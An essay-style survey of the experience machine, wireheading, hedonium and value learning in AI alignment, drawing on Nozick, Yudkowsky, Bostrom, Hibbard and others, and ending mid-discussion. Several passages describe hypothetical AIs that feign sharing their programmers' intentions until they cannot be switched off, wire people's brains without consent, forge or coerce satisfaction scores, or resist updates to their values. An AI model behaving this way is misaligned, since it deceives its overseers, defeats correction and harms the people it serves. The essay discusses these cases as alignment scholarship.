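# The experience machine in AI alignment: wireheading, hedonium and the specification of human values

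## Nozick's experience machine and Yudkowsky's case against happiness as the only value

The experience machine is a thought experiment about whether anything matters in a life besides how it feels to the person living it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) introduced it in *The Experience Machine*, a passage from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a device that gives people any experiences they choose while they float in a tank, unaware that none of it is real. Philosophers have mostly used the thought experiment to argue against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Writers on artificial intelligence apply it to the practical question of what goal to give a very capable AI. "Make people happy" is an obvious candidate. If people want more than happiness, an AI that pursued only happiness could produce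 a future that they would reject.

### The machine and the argument

In Nozick's story, neuropsychologists stimulate the customer's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out briefly between choices. While inside, she believes it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so she has no duty to stay out and look after them. Nozick returned to the case in *The Examined Life* (1989) and made it a single choice for the rest of one's life. He also set aside whether we could know that we are not already in a machine and whether the machine's world might itself count as real, two questions the story tends to raise. He asked only whether a life inside would be the best life, or tie for best.

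The philosopher Ben Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reconstructs the argument like this:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for a person.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

The hedonism in these premises is a view about well-being, or what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Hedonism about value is a broader view about what makes a whole world good. The argument also applies to this broader view, given the modest assumption that what is good for people counts towards how good their world is. If contact with reality makes lives better, then pleasure is not the only good thing a world can contain.

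Nozick gave three reasons for not plugging in. First, people want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. He called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, they want to stay open to a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He then imagined two more machines to address such objections. A transformation machine would turn its user into whatever sort of person she wished to be, and a result machine would produce in the world whatever effects she would have produced. He still objected that people using these machines would not be living their own lives.

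Readers disagree about what the experience machine proves. Fred Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, compared Nozick's passage to a Rorschach test, and Bramble reports Feldman's complaint that Nozick wrote in 1974 about what matters to us and never about what is good for us. By 1989 Nozick was explicit that he meant the stronger claim that contact with reality is important whether or not anyone wants it. People might value reality and be wrong to. But the psychological claim that they do value it may be enough for giving an AI a goal, since most people who work on the problem want an AI that serves what people value, and they can leave open whether people are right to value it.

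Nozick's 1989 book also contains an argument about maximising happiness. Suppose two lives contain the same total happiness, but it rises over time in one and falls in the other. Nozick thought most people would prefer the first life and would give up some total happiness to have it. So even people who cared only about happiness would not simply want the largest total.

### Wireheading

Twenty years before Nozick wrote about the experience machine, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954) that electrodes could reward a rat's brain directly. The discovery was partly luck. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds, a rat wandered about an open field while he used a hand-held button to send quarter-second trains of current into its brain, and he noticed that it kept returning to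 the spot where it had received the last shock.

The experimenters then let the rats stimulate themselves. A rat with a pedal that did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current, the rate rose to 200 or more. Some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's textbook page *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. Rats will also choose the current over food and water, according to the review *Dopamine and Beyond*. This behavior shows how strongly a rat wants the current, but not whether the rat enjoys it.

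Wireheading means stimulating a reward or pleasure mechanism directly instead of bringing about what it normally responds to. In AI the word covers two failures. An AI that wireheads itself takes control of its own reward signal, sets it to the maximum and neglects its task. An AI that wireheads people stimulates their brains because somebody gave it the goal of making them happy. The second AI may be working exactly as designed, and the fault is in its goal. Nozick's experience machine is relevant to this second failure, but it gives people a whole simulated life, with novels and friends in it, while a wire in the pleasure centre supplies only the pleasure.

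### Does refusing the machine show what people value?

Most people turn the machine down, which is evidence that they share Nozick's intuition. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 77% of 1,642 respondents would not enter and 13% would, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and only 16% chose to plug in. Some of the others gave irrelevant reasons. About a third of the refusers ignored the terms of the story, such as by worrying that the machine might break down, according to Lorenzo Buscicchi's *The Experience Machine* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Another 9% thought that coming out every two years would be depressing.

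Felipe De Brigard, then a philosophy graduate student at the University of North Carolina, suspected a more general cause and reversed the scenario. He asked undergraduates to imagine a man coming to their door and explaining that, because of a mix-up, their whole life so far had been a simulation, and then asked whether they would like to unplug. Among students told nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay in the machine, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. The figure was 87% among those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The groups were small, with 24 students each according to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018).

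De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates the bias with mugs and electricity. Experimenters randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, and only about 10% accepted a free offer to swap. Other researchers offered electricity customers six mixes of price and reliability, with one marked as their current service. About 60% preferred their own mix, both among customers with expensive, reliable service and among those with cheaper, less reliable service, while 6% preferred the other group's. On average, people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. To detect the bias, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a reversal test, which swaps the option that counts as the present state and checks whether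 people's answers swap too. If people refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it, love of reality cannot explain both refusals.

De Brigard's results support this explanation less clearly than some summaries suggest. Buscicchi uses the prison group to measure the shift, but a person can value reality and still prefer a pleasant simulation to prison. The group that was told nothing about real life is a fairer comparison, and a slim majority of it chose reality. Richard Rowland (2017) also points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard reversed the bias rather than removing it, because the machine was the status quo for these students.

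Weijers tried to eliminate the bias entirely. His students read about Boris, a stranger who learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all of his best experiences in the machine. Boris must choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Asked which would be best for Boris himself, 54.5% of 77 students picked the machine. It is hard to tell how much of the jump from 16% is due to status quo bias, because the two stories differ in several ways. In an earlier run, Weijers varied only Boris's history. With the half-and-half history, 60% chose the machine, compared with 48% without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

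Attachment to the present may not be a bias. People who left the machine would lose their friends and their home, and Basil Smith, another philosopher who ran such surveys, thinks it is rational to hold on to those, as Weijers (2019) explains in *There's No Place Like Home*. Later surveys of American online workers partly support Smith, because respondents seemed to value reality much less without the people they knew. When Weijers offered them a personal machine, 42% of 140 said they should accept. When he added that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% of 101 said so.

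Rowland objected to the Boris study on different grounds. Boris's life in the machine is far more pleasant than his life outside, so someone who values both reality and pleasure could easily choose the machine for him. Rowland rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. Buscicchi complains that participants couldn't call the lives equally good, but Rowland did ask for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. Buscicchi's other complaint, the "freebie problem", is that anyone less than certain of hedonism should choose reality when they lose no happiness by doing so. This is harder to answer. By the same reasoning, anyone who chooses a goal for an AI without being certain of hedonism has grounds to give reality at least some weight.

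The survey closest to the AI question asked about constant pleasure rather than a simulation. In 2021, Inglis had participants at a Chinese university imagine every sentient being hooked up to a machine that supplies a constant, heroin-like high, and asked whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3% said yes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Buscicchi cautions that the participants may have found the scenario boring or disgusting, which differs from judging it worthless.

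Bramble thinks most of the experimental work misses Nozick's point. On his reading, Nozick asks what we would choose only to help us see that plugging in would not be best, and that judgement could be correct even if our choices are biased. Critics can reply that the judgement has suspect origins too. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who cared about honesty and real accomplishment left more descendants, so we would have the intuition whether or not it were true. Bramble answers that such critics must explain which intuitions about well-being they still trust. Nozick also gave an example that doesn't involve a machine. Few parents would wish for their child a happy life in which the friends secretly sneer, the spouse is unfaithful and the child never finds out. Neither fear of electrodes nor attachment to one's own present life can explain that reaction.

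The argument no longer works as the quick refutation of hedonism found in textbooks, but the experiments do not vindicate hedonism either. Half of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine, although a hedonist who expected more pleasure in Monaco should unplug. Boris would have had vastly more enjoyment in the machine, yet 45% of respondents still chose reality for him. Weijers concluded only that the Boris case gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) goes further and cites people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life, but Second Life users know they are in a virtual world and meet real people there. The surveys make it likely that many people give reality some weight, though it is very unclear how much pleasure they would trade for it. An AI whose goal gives reality no weight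 would therefore probably still neglect something many people value.

### Yudkowsky's pills

*Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) raises the same question without mentioning Nozick. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote early and at length about the danger of giving AI the wrong goals, begins with a conversation he had with the futurist Greg Stock, who had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real joy. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. Stock replied that they would be so much more fun that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. They disagreed about whether the feeling was what mattered, not about how the pills would feel.

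Yudkowsky could not assume that his readers would agree with him. When Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's machine with an "experience pill", the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Their pill is less threatening than the tank because it changes how life feels but leaves the user's view of the world intact, though Stock's pill also leaves that view intact.

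The essay's main argument is that to reduce every human desire to a desire for happiness, one's own or someone else's, a hedonist would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that counts. Yudkowsky accepts that happiness is at stake in almost everything we do, but this doesn't make it our only reason for acting. A writer with a headache who takes an ibuprofen and gets back to work values the relief for its own sake, but it need not be his only reason or even his main one. Even if happiness supplied nine tenths of the reason for every choice anyone ever made, the remaining tenth would come from something else that people value, and the reduction would fail.

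Yudkowsky then considers the opposite extreme, art that nobody ever sees, such as a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room. He would not value it, and he cannot think of any lifeless object that he values as an end. Everything he cares about involves people and their experiences somewhere. He argues that experience can be necessary for value without being sufficient, so a hedonist cannot conclude from this that all the value lies in the experience. On his account, full value requires both an objective part, the genuine discovery that the pill leaves out, and a subjective part, a person who takes joy in it, which is missing in the screensaver case.

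Yudkowsky's remaining cases are about other people's futures. He would be disturbed if people retreated into holodecks, the simulated environments of *Star Trek*, and fell in love with mindless characters, even if those people never found out. He also cares whether people reach a good outcome through their own efforts. If an unseen puppet master had arranged everything, he would think less of humanity's achievement, even though nobody inside that future could tell. He adds that this becomes a serious ethical issue once there are agents powerful enough to adjust people's lives without their knowledge. Status quo bias affects these cases less than Nozick's because they concern which future to bring about, not whether to give up one's own life, but the evidence is still one man's report of what he values.

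### Complexity of value

Yudkowsky generalized from cases like these to the complexity of value thesis, which holds that what humans care about cannot be compressed into one or a few simple rules. *Complexity of value* states the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. In these terms, the thesis is that an AI that had to act well without learning anything further from humans would need a large amount of data in its goal. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation as well as pleasure.

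Yudkowsky argues against shortening the list by treating some items as means to others. Freedom usually makes people happier, so a weak optimiser for happiness, able only to nudge society, might well promote freedom. A powerful one could find a third option that produces far more happiness than freedom does, such as a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would then have no use for freedom.

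The thesis is that value contains many independent facts, that no simple principle generates them, and that value is fragile. Fragility means that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. The missing bytes might be the ones that require somebody conscious to live the good life. Yudkowsky supports the second claim with a counting argument. There are $2^{8000}$ strings of 1,000 bytes and fewer than $2^{7921}$ programs of 990 bytes or less, so programs that short can produce fewer than one in $2^{79}$ of the strings. But the count applies to strings drawn at random, which human values were not. It gives a reason to expect complexity before examining human values, but evidence about people could still overturn that expectation.

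Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, questioned that evidence in an online discussion of the thesis. Yudkowsky had explained the complexity of human motives by their evolution. Dai accepted that our apparent values are complicated, but asked whether they are our actual values, meaning the ones we would endorse in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting our intuitions and principles until they fit together. He suggested that much of what looks like value might be mere behaviour that we would drop on reflection. He feels boredom, for example, but could see no clear reason to turn it into a preference about the future, and when he looked for one he suspected himself of wanting to seem like someone who enjoys a challenge. On this view, a person needs a reason to treat an impulse as a value, but not to leave it out. Nozick leaned towards trusting the impulse, and asked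 readers who would plug in to notice whether they had first wanted to refuse, before theory persuaded them otherwise.

Vladimir Nesov, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the presumption should be against simple values. He argued that very few of all possible values are simple and that brains are full of accidental detail, so expecting all that detail to reduce to a short rule is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai answered that some of the detail is plainly irrelevant, such as a Tourette sufferer's tendency to curse, and that Nesov needed a further argument to show that much of the rest is relevant. Dai has a point. Nesov's reply makes simple values improbable for a mind about which we know nothing else, but some people already feel strongly that morality should be simple, and reflection might well lead them to adopt simple values.

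Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term effects of AI, questioned whether valuing only happiness is in fact simple. A utilitarian has to decide how to count duplicate minds, whether to maximise the total or the average, how to compare infinite worlds, and what counts as a pleasure, including whether a program feels ten times as much if it stores a bigger number in a register. Sixty years of work had not produced a theory precise enough to put into code. Shulman also thought that many complex values would survive reflection, because someone who wants varied experiences, or the safety of the people she loves, does not want to stop wanting them. Such values seemed to him hardly more arbitrary than any version of hedonism precise enough to settle these questions.

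Dai conceded that Shulman's list may show that nobody is likely to get values right by writing them down by hand, but said it does not show that human values are much more complex than those of a pleasure maximiser. He also noted that utilitarians had little motive to be so precise until recently. The disagreement affects what AI researchers should do. If the right answer about what to value is as complex as our motives, they can rule out any plan that relies on a person writing it down, and the AI will have to learn it from people. If the answer is simple, someone might find it within a few decades and write it down directly, and the main danger would be doing so too early.

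## What an AI told to maximise happiness would do: wired brains and hedonium

Suppose someone gave a powerful AI the fixed goal of maximising happiness. The programmer would have to define happiness, but programming languages have no term for it. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, points out that a philosopher's paraphrase would not help, because the definition has to end in mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. The programmer would therefore pick something more definite to stand for happiness, and the AI would maximise that.

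### From smiles to satisfied desires

One of Bostrom's examples is an AI with the goal of making people smile. It could tell jokes, as its programmers imagine, but paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin takes less work and is more reliable, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in a summary written for the IEET, a technology think tank. If the programmers forbid the AI to interfere with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom calls it perverse instantiation when an AI fulfils its stated goal in a way that defeats its designers' intention. The idea is as old as the stories of genies and King Midas, according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book.

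Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, use a "Golem Genie" to explain why an AI would take such shortcuts. The genie announces that it will return in fifty years, collect a set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe until the end of time. It is named after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows orders to the letter. The genie is dangerous because it is enormously powerful and takes instructions literally. It can use methods that no human would expect, and it lacks the common sense people use to fill the gaps in an instruction. They think a sufficiently powerful AI with a precisely coded goal would be dangerous in the same way.

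A programmer who doesn't trust smiles as a measure of happiness might use people's own reports of how satisfied they are. The AI could raise the scores by improving people's lives, but it would be easier to drug the respondents, threaten anyone who gives a low score, or fill in the forms itself. The programmer wanted high scores because they normally indicate that people's lives are going well, but they stop indicating this once a powerful AI manipulates them directly. Companies that train chatbots on users' approval give them a much weaker version of this goal.

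Happiness can also be defined by what happens in the brain. Muehlhauser and Helm draw on research suggesting that pleasure is a "pleasure gloss" that certain brain regions, known as hedonic hotspots, add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. An AI told to maximise human pleasure in this sense could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to apply the maximum gloss to everything people feel. Muehlhauser and Helm compare the result to plugging everybody into Nozick's experience machine. The AI could also rewire people to get the maximum gloss from a single experience that is easy to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground.

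A hedonist can reject the frozen smiles and the forged surveys because neither requires anyone to be happy. The maximum gloss is harder to reject because the people in that case really are enjoying themselves. They have lost everything else, but on the hedonist's view nothing else was good in itself. But the definition must still identify the right brain activity. An AI that mistook wanting for pleasure, an easy mistake to make about Olds and Milner's rats, could produce craving everywhere instead of pleasure.

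An AI told to satisfy people's desires, instead of making them happy, could do so by changing what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm count a desire as satisfied only if the thing a person wants actually happens, so a simulated novel would not satisfy the desire to write a real one. Even so, they think the AI would probably score higher by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a utopia for people as they are. One reason is that people's preferences contradict one another, so no world could satisfy them all. Another is that people often want things that only one of them can have. Rewiring solves both problems, but it also removes the desires the programmer set out to satisfy.

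Bostrom argues that an AI could understand what its programmers meant and still do all this, because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Their intentions would matter to it only as a means to that goal. It might learn what they were in order to pretend to share them until nobody could switch it off.

A participant in the reading group raised a better objection, using the example of an AI told to make ten paperclips. Anyone who can specify "make ten paperclips" precisely enough for an AI to act on it should also be able to specify "without disturbing the rest of the world". Likewise, a programmer who could define happiness could probably define the exceptions. The objection is strong if the AI's goal can use concepts the AI has learned for itself. It is weaker if people have to write the goal by hand, because every exception then needs its own definition,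 and Bostrom's smile example shows how easily a definition can miss something. Danaher mentions a related criticism by Richard Loosemore, who says the literalness problem assumes a style of AI that developers don't have to build.

### Pleasure without consent

Nozick's customer chooses to enter the experience machine, but the people in the AI scenarios are given no choice. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it pleases the sponsor by answering questions helpfully, showing a delightful personality and making money. Once it is capable enough, it implants electrodes in the sponsor's pleasure centres, though the sponsor may not have wanted to become "a grinning idiot".

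The lack of choice makes these scenarios worse than Nozick's, but also less useful as evidence against hedonism. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that since we dislike the thought of worlds with maximal pleasure, pleasure is probably not the only thing we value. But some of that dislike may be of the force involved, and a person who would willingly enter Nozick's machine could still object to being forced into it. A hedonist can add that we have learned to dislike force because it usually causes suffering. This makes little difference to the programmer, because a goal that includes only pleasure omits what people care about, whether that is reality or being asked.

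Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, describes a version in which nobody uses force. In *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (2014), he imagines all humans lying in bed on life support, with electrodes giving them the most pleasurable experiences their brains allow. He expects nearly everyone to reject this future because its inhabitants have nothing left to strive for. But people can only strive for something that is missing. Supplying it would improve the future, and repeating such improvements may lead back to the electrodes. Häggström worries that no future would then be good enough for us. A reader of his blog replied that people can value the whole process of setting a goal, running into difficulties and overcoming them. Handing them the result would cut that process short, so it need not be an improvement.

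### Hedonium and utilitronium

An AI whose goal counts pleasure in any mind would not need to keep humans, since a human brain is unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that an action is right if no other available action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. Given this theory as its goal, Muehlhauser and Helm's genie gathers all available resources and fills the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each living through an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible.

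Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible. EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits the word to Carl Shulman, who used it in a blog post of 24 March 2012 about whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. Shulman also named the equivalent for pain, dolorium. Utilitronium, an older and broader term, means matter arranged to produce as much as possible of whatever a utilitarian theory counts as good, which could be satisfied preferences instead of pleasure. A LessWrong wiki entry created on 7 June 2010 already mentions the concept's appearance in comments on the site, though the first use is hard to find. The entry extends the term beyond utilitarianism, so that for an AI that values only paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips.

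The difference between the two words, which many writers treat as synonyms, matters to anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex. The LessWrong entry points out that no uniform material is best for complex values. Only someone who has already decided that pleasure is the thing to maximise would aim for hedonium.

Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might get as much pleasure as possible from its resources. It builds hardware optimised for computation and uses it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. Then it removes whatever the euphoria does not require. It might keep the reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception, language and the ability to plan. It might simulate the remaining circuitry only coarsely, without the lower-level activity of neurons. It could also store the results of recurring calculations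 instead of repeating them, and have many minds share most of their underlying machinery.

There may be no one left to enjoy the pleasure. A mind with no memory or language cannot look forward to its pleasure or recognise it as its own, but a hedonist can reply that an animal or a baby may enjoy things without doing either. The later cuts raise a worse problem. If feeling depends on the brain's processing actually taking place, replacing that processing with stored answers may remove the feeling. If a million minds share nearly all their machinery, they may amount to one mind that the AI has counted a million times. The AI makes only cuts that preserve pleasure as it defines it, so a mistake in its definition could fill the universe with machinery that feels nothing, which would be worthless by the hedonist's own standard.

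The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the quantity is well defined. Shulman's comparison requires units of pleasure that can be counted per joule of energy, and Knutsson asks what one unit would be. A leading proposal is the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice. But a machine designed to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might not seem to us to enjoy itself more than a person does. It would then be maximising the measure rather than pleasure itself, much as the AI did with the smiles.

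Some people would accept hedonium only if each pleasure belonged to a life with a past, plans and relationships. That condition ensures that someone enjoys the pleasure, but they would have to explain why the life matters if pleasure is the only good. The most natural explanation is that other parts of the life are good too.

### Whether to build it

If the AI correctly identifies what pleasure is, and hedonistic utilitarianism is true, then converting the reachable universe into hedonium seems morally required. Humans would die, because preserving or simulating them would use resources that could produce more pleasure in another form.

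In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) distinguishes two ways this could happen. If any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral truth and feel compelled to act on it, then building a superintelligence would doom us whatever goal we gave it. If not, its designers might be able to choose its values, and would have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

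Bostrom suggests a compromise. The AI would convert almost everything into hedonium but set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. By his count, that would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. If every galaxy could yield the same amount, the preserve would reduce the total pleasure by at most one part in a hundred billion, since its inhabitants would enjoy themselves too. Bostrom admits that anyone who prefers this option does not put acting morally above everything else, but he thinks it is still consistent with giving morality great weight.

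Häggström disagrees in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), arguing that the pleasure elsewhere is irrelevant because the decision affects only the Milky Way. In his example, the preserve holds $10^{24}$ thriving beings where hedonium would have supported $10^{45}$ even happier ones, so Bostrom would be giving up $10^{21}$ happy beings for each one he kept. Häggström thinks this would dwarf every other immoral act ever carried out on Earth, and compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and objects only to the claim that this preference takes morality seriously.

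If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, Häggström is right, because total pleasure is what matters and a large loss is still large however much pleasure exists elsewhere. But the compromise makes more sense as a bargain between people who disagree about morality. A hedonist who might otherwise lose the argument and get no hedonium should be glad to give up one galaxy to secure the rest.

### Gradients of bliss

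David Pearce, a British philosopher, wants to increase pleasure enormously without replacing the world's inhabitants. In *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017), he proposes using genetic engineering to raise everyone's hedonic set-point, the level of well-being around which a person's mood fluctuates. His model is the small minority of people who are exceedingly happy almost all the time but whose moods still rise and fall normally in response to events. Pearce hopes our descendants' lowest moments will be better than our best ones, and calls such lives "gradients of intelligent bliss".

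He argues that the gradients are necessary because a creature needs good and bad signals to learn. Wireheading rewards everything equally, so it destroys sensitivity to the environment. It also removes the motive to raise children, so humanity would die out if everyone did it. A person living on gradients would still notice when a friend was in trouble or a theory was wrong. Her pleasure would depend on what was really happening, which answers a good part of Nozick's objection.

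The opposite prospect is a utilitronium shockwave, in which self-replicating probes spread out at close to the speed of light and convert all the matter they reach into utilitronium. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, thinks classical utilitarians, who count pleasure and suffering equally, are committed to working towards this even if it is thousands of years away. He suspects that almost everyone is unmoved by the prospect because they expect to lose their identity in it. He is not sure this is a good reason, since people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of identity during it. The comparison is not quite fair, because that loss is temporary.

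Pearce's practical case for gradients is much weaker if a powerful AI is available. People need to stay alert to their surroundings only if they have to look after themselves, and Pearce concedes that in the far future they might leave everything unpleasant or mundane to machines and enjoy uniform bliss. An AI that maximised pleasure could look after them, and would then have no reason to allow dips in their pleasure. Gradients would survive only if somebody valued intelligence or contact with the world for its own sake and included that in the AI's goal.

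Pearce is a negative utilitarian, meaning he gives preventing suffering priority over creating pleasure. On his website, HedWeb, he says this view would not oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation to make room for utilitronium. But Muehlhauser and Helm point out that an AI with the goal of minimising human suffering could achieve it by painlessly killing everyone. Pearce answers the charge that his view favours extinction by saying that only humans or their successors can end the suffering of wild animals. That is a good reason to keep humans around today, but it would not apply to an AI that could also end all animal life.

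He also offers a compromise much like Bostrom's, in which the shockwave spreads everywhere except the region where people live. He expects most opponents to accept it, since few people today would mind if someone turned a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium.

### Hedonium in recent longtermist work

Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a moral priority, have recently returned to this question. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, examines how easily humanity could reach a nearly ideal future. One example is a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. If knowledge, friendship and beauty are good in themselves, that future loses almost everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, a civilisation of scholars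 and friends wastes resources that could have supported happiness machines. Today, following either theory leads to similar choices, because the things that improve people's lives usually make them happier as well. The choices would differ greatly once a civilisation could design minds from scratch. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not say which theory is right, and conclude that often no option is safe on every reasonable view.

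They cite Shulman's hedonium in a more general argument. On what they call linear views, value keeps growing in proportion to the resources used, and each region of space contributes independently. Some way of using a given quantity of resources should then be the most valuable, and the best future would repeat it as often as possible. They leave open whether the thing repeated would be a planet with a long history or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. So someone with complex values, as well as a hedonist, could want to fill the universe with copies of one thing, provided it was large enough to contain the variety she cares about.

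Their figures also show a loss that Bostrom's and Pearce's compromises leave out. They estimate that humanity could reach 20 billion galaxies, fewer than Bostrom assumed. On a linear view, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Someone who thinks that rich human lives are what matters, and that more of them is always better, would therefore lose nearly everything under the compromise. Only people content with one galaxy would lose little. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, a comment apparently by one of them warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best value would be barren. Our own world without its pain might be such a future, and it could still be wonderful.

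Linear views also have counterintuitive implications. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion happy, free people live at any one time, and compare it with a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is far better, and would be worth roughly 200,000 times as much even if the utopia filled the Milky Way perfectly. Some philosophers avoid this result by limiting how much value there can be. If the limit applies to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough, the last galaxy adds very little and Bostrom's appeal to fractions works after all. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such views have serious problems, and a hedonist who adopted one could no longer simply add pleasures together.

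## Learning values from people whose preferences the AI can change

Value learning is the main alternative to giving an AI a fixed goal such as happiness. The AI infers what people value from evidence such as their choices, their ratings or what they say on reflection, so it could learn that they value friendship and freedom as well as pleasure. But an AI that can change people, for example by wiring their brains, can also change this evidence.

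### Present values and future values

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard compares writing down human values to translating between languages. Programs that followed expert linguists' rules translated badly because language has too many special cases, and programs that learned from large samples of real usage did better. People also describe their own values unreliably. In experiments Hibbard cites, men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men explained why they preferred it.

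An AI must be powerful to learn human values accurately, but it is dangerous until it has learned them. Hibbard therefore proposes two agents. The first only observes people, including their conversations with simple assistants, and produces a model of the world that contains a model of each person. The second agent acts, and it scores a possible future by asking the simulated version of each person to rate their life there from 0 to 1 and averaging the ratings.

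The result depends on whether the simulated person gives the rating before or after the AI has acted. Write $z'$ for a possible future, $h_d(z')$ for person $d$'s life in it, and $u_d$ for that person's values. Hibbard's first formula takes the values from the future as well:

$$u_d(z')\big(h_d(z')\big)$$

An agent that maximises this score can improve people's lives, or it can operate on their brains until they rate anything highly. Hibbard admits that his own proposal of 2001 had the same flaw. It rewarded an AI for happy faces and voices, much like Bostrom's goal of making people smile. His corrected formula takes the values from the present, $z_m$:

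$$u_d(z_m)\big(h_d(z')\big)$$

Now people as they are today rate the future, and the agent gains nothing by changing what they value.

Suppose a woman rates a wired life 2 out of 10 today but would rate it 10 once wired. Instead of wiring her, the AI could help her find better work near her friends, or persuade her to spend ten years learning the cello.

| Option | Her rating today | Her rating afterwards |
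|---|---|---|
| Wired life | 2 | 10 |
| Better work near her friends | 7 | 7 |
| Ten years learning the cello | 4 | 9 |

An AI that judges outcomes by the values a person will have afterwards would wire her brain so that she approves of the result. An AI that uses her present values would find her the job she wants, which is much better. But it would also decide against introducing her to the cello, even though she would come to love it for reasons she cannot appreciate yet. The AI cannot tell from her ratings alone that learning the cello would change her values through education, while the wiring would change them through surgery.

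Hibbard has the AI relearn people's values periodically so that it doesn't hold them to their present values for ever, since nobody today would want an AI to enforce the prejudices of past centuries. But an agent that serves today's values has an incentive to prevent an update that would make it serve different ones. To solve this problem, Hibbard proposes a more elaborate agent that models itself. Even if that works, an AI could change people's values by accident, for example by making some habits easier than others. The next update would then record the altered values as the ones to serve.

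### Knowing how it feels

The woman may rate the wire at 2 because she doesn't know how good it feels. In Hibbard's scheme, the simulated person explores a detailed representation of the future without living in it, which Hibbard concedes is less accurate than experience. If she would approve of wireheading once she knew how it felt, should the AI count that approval?

In a 2010 online discussion, Wei Dai considered an AI that serves extrapolated preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. He suggested that such an AI might tell people they would prefer to be wireheaded if they knew what it was like. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, replied in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010).

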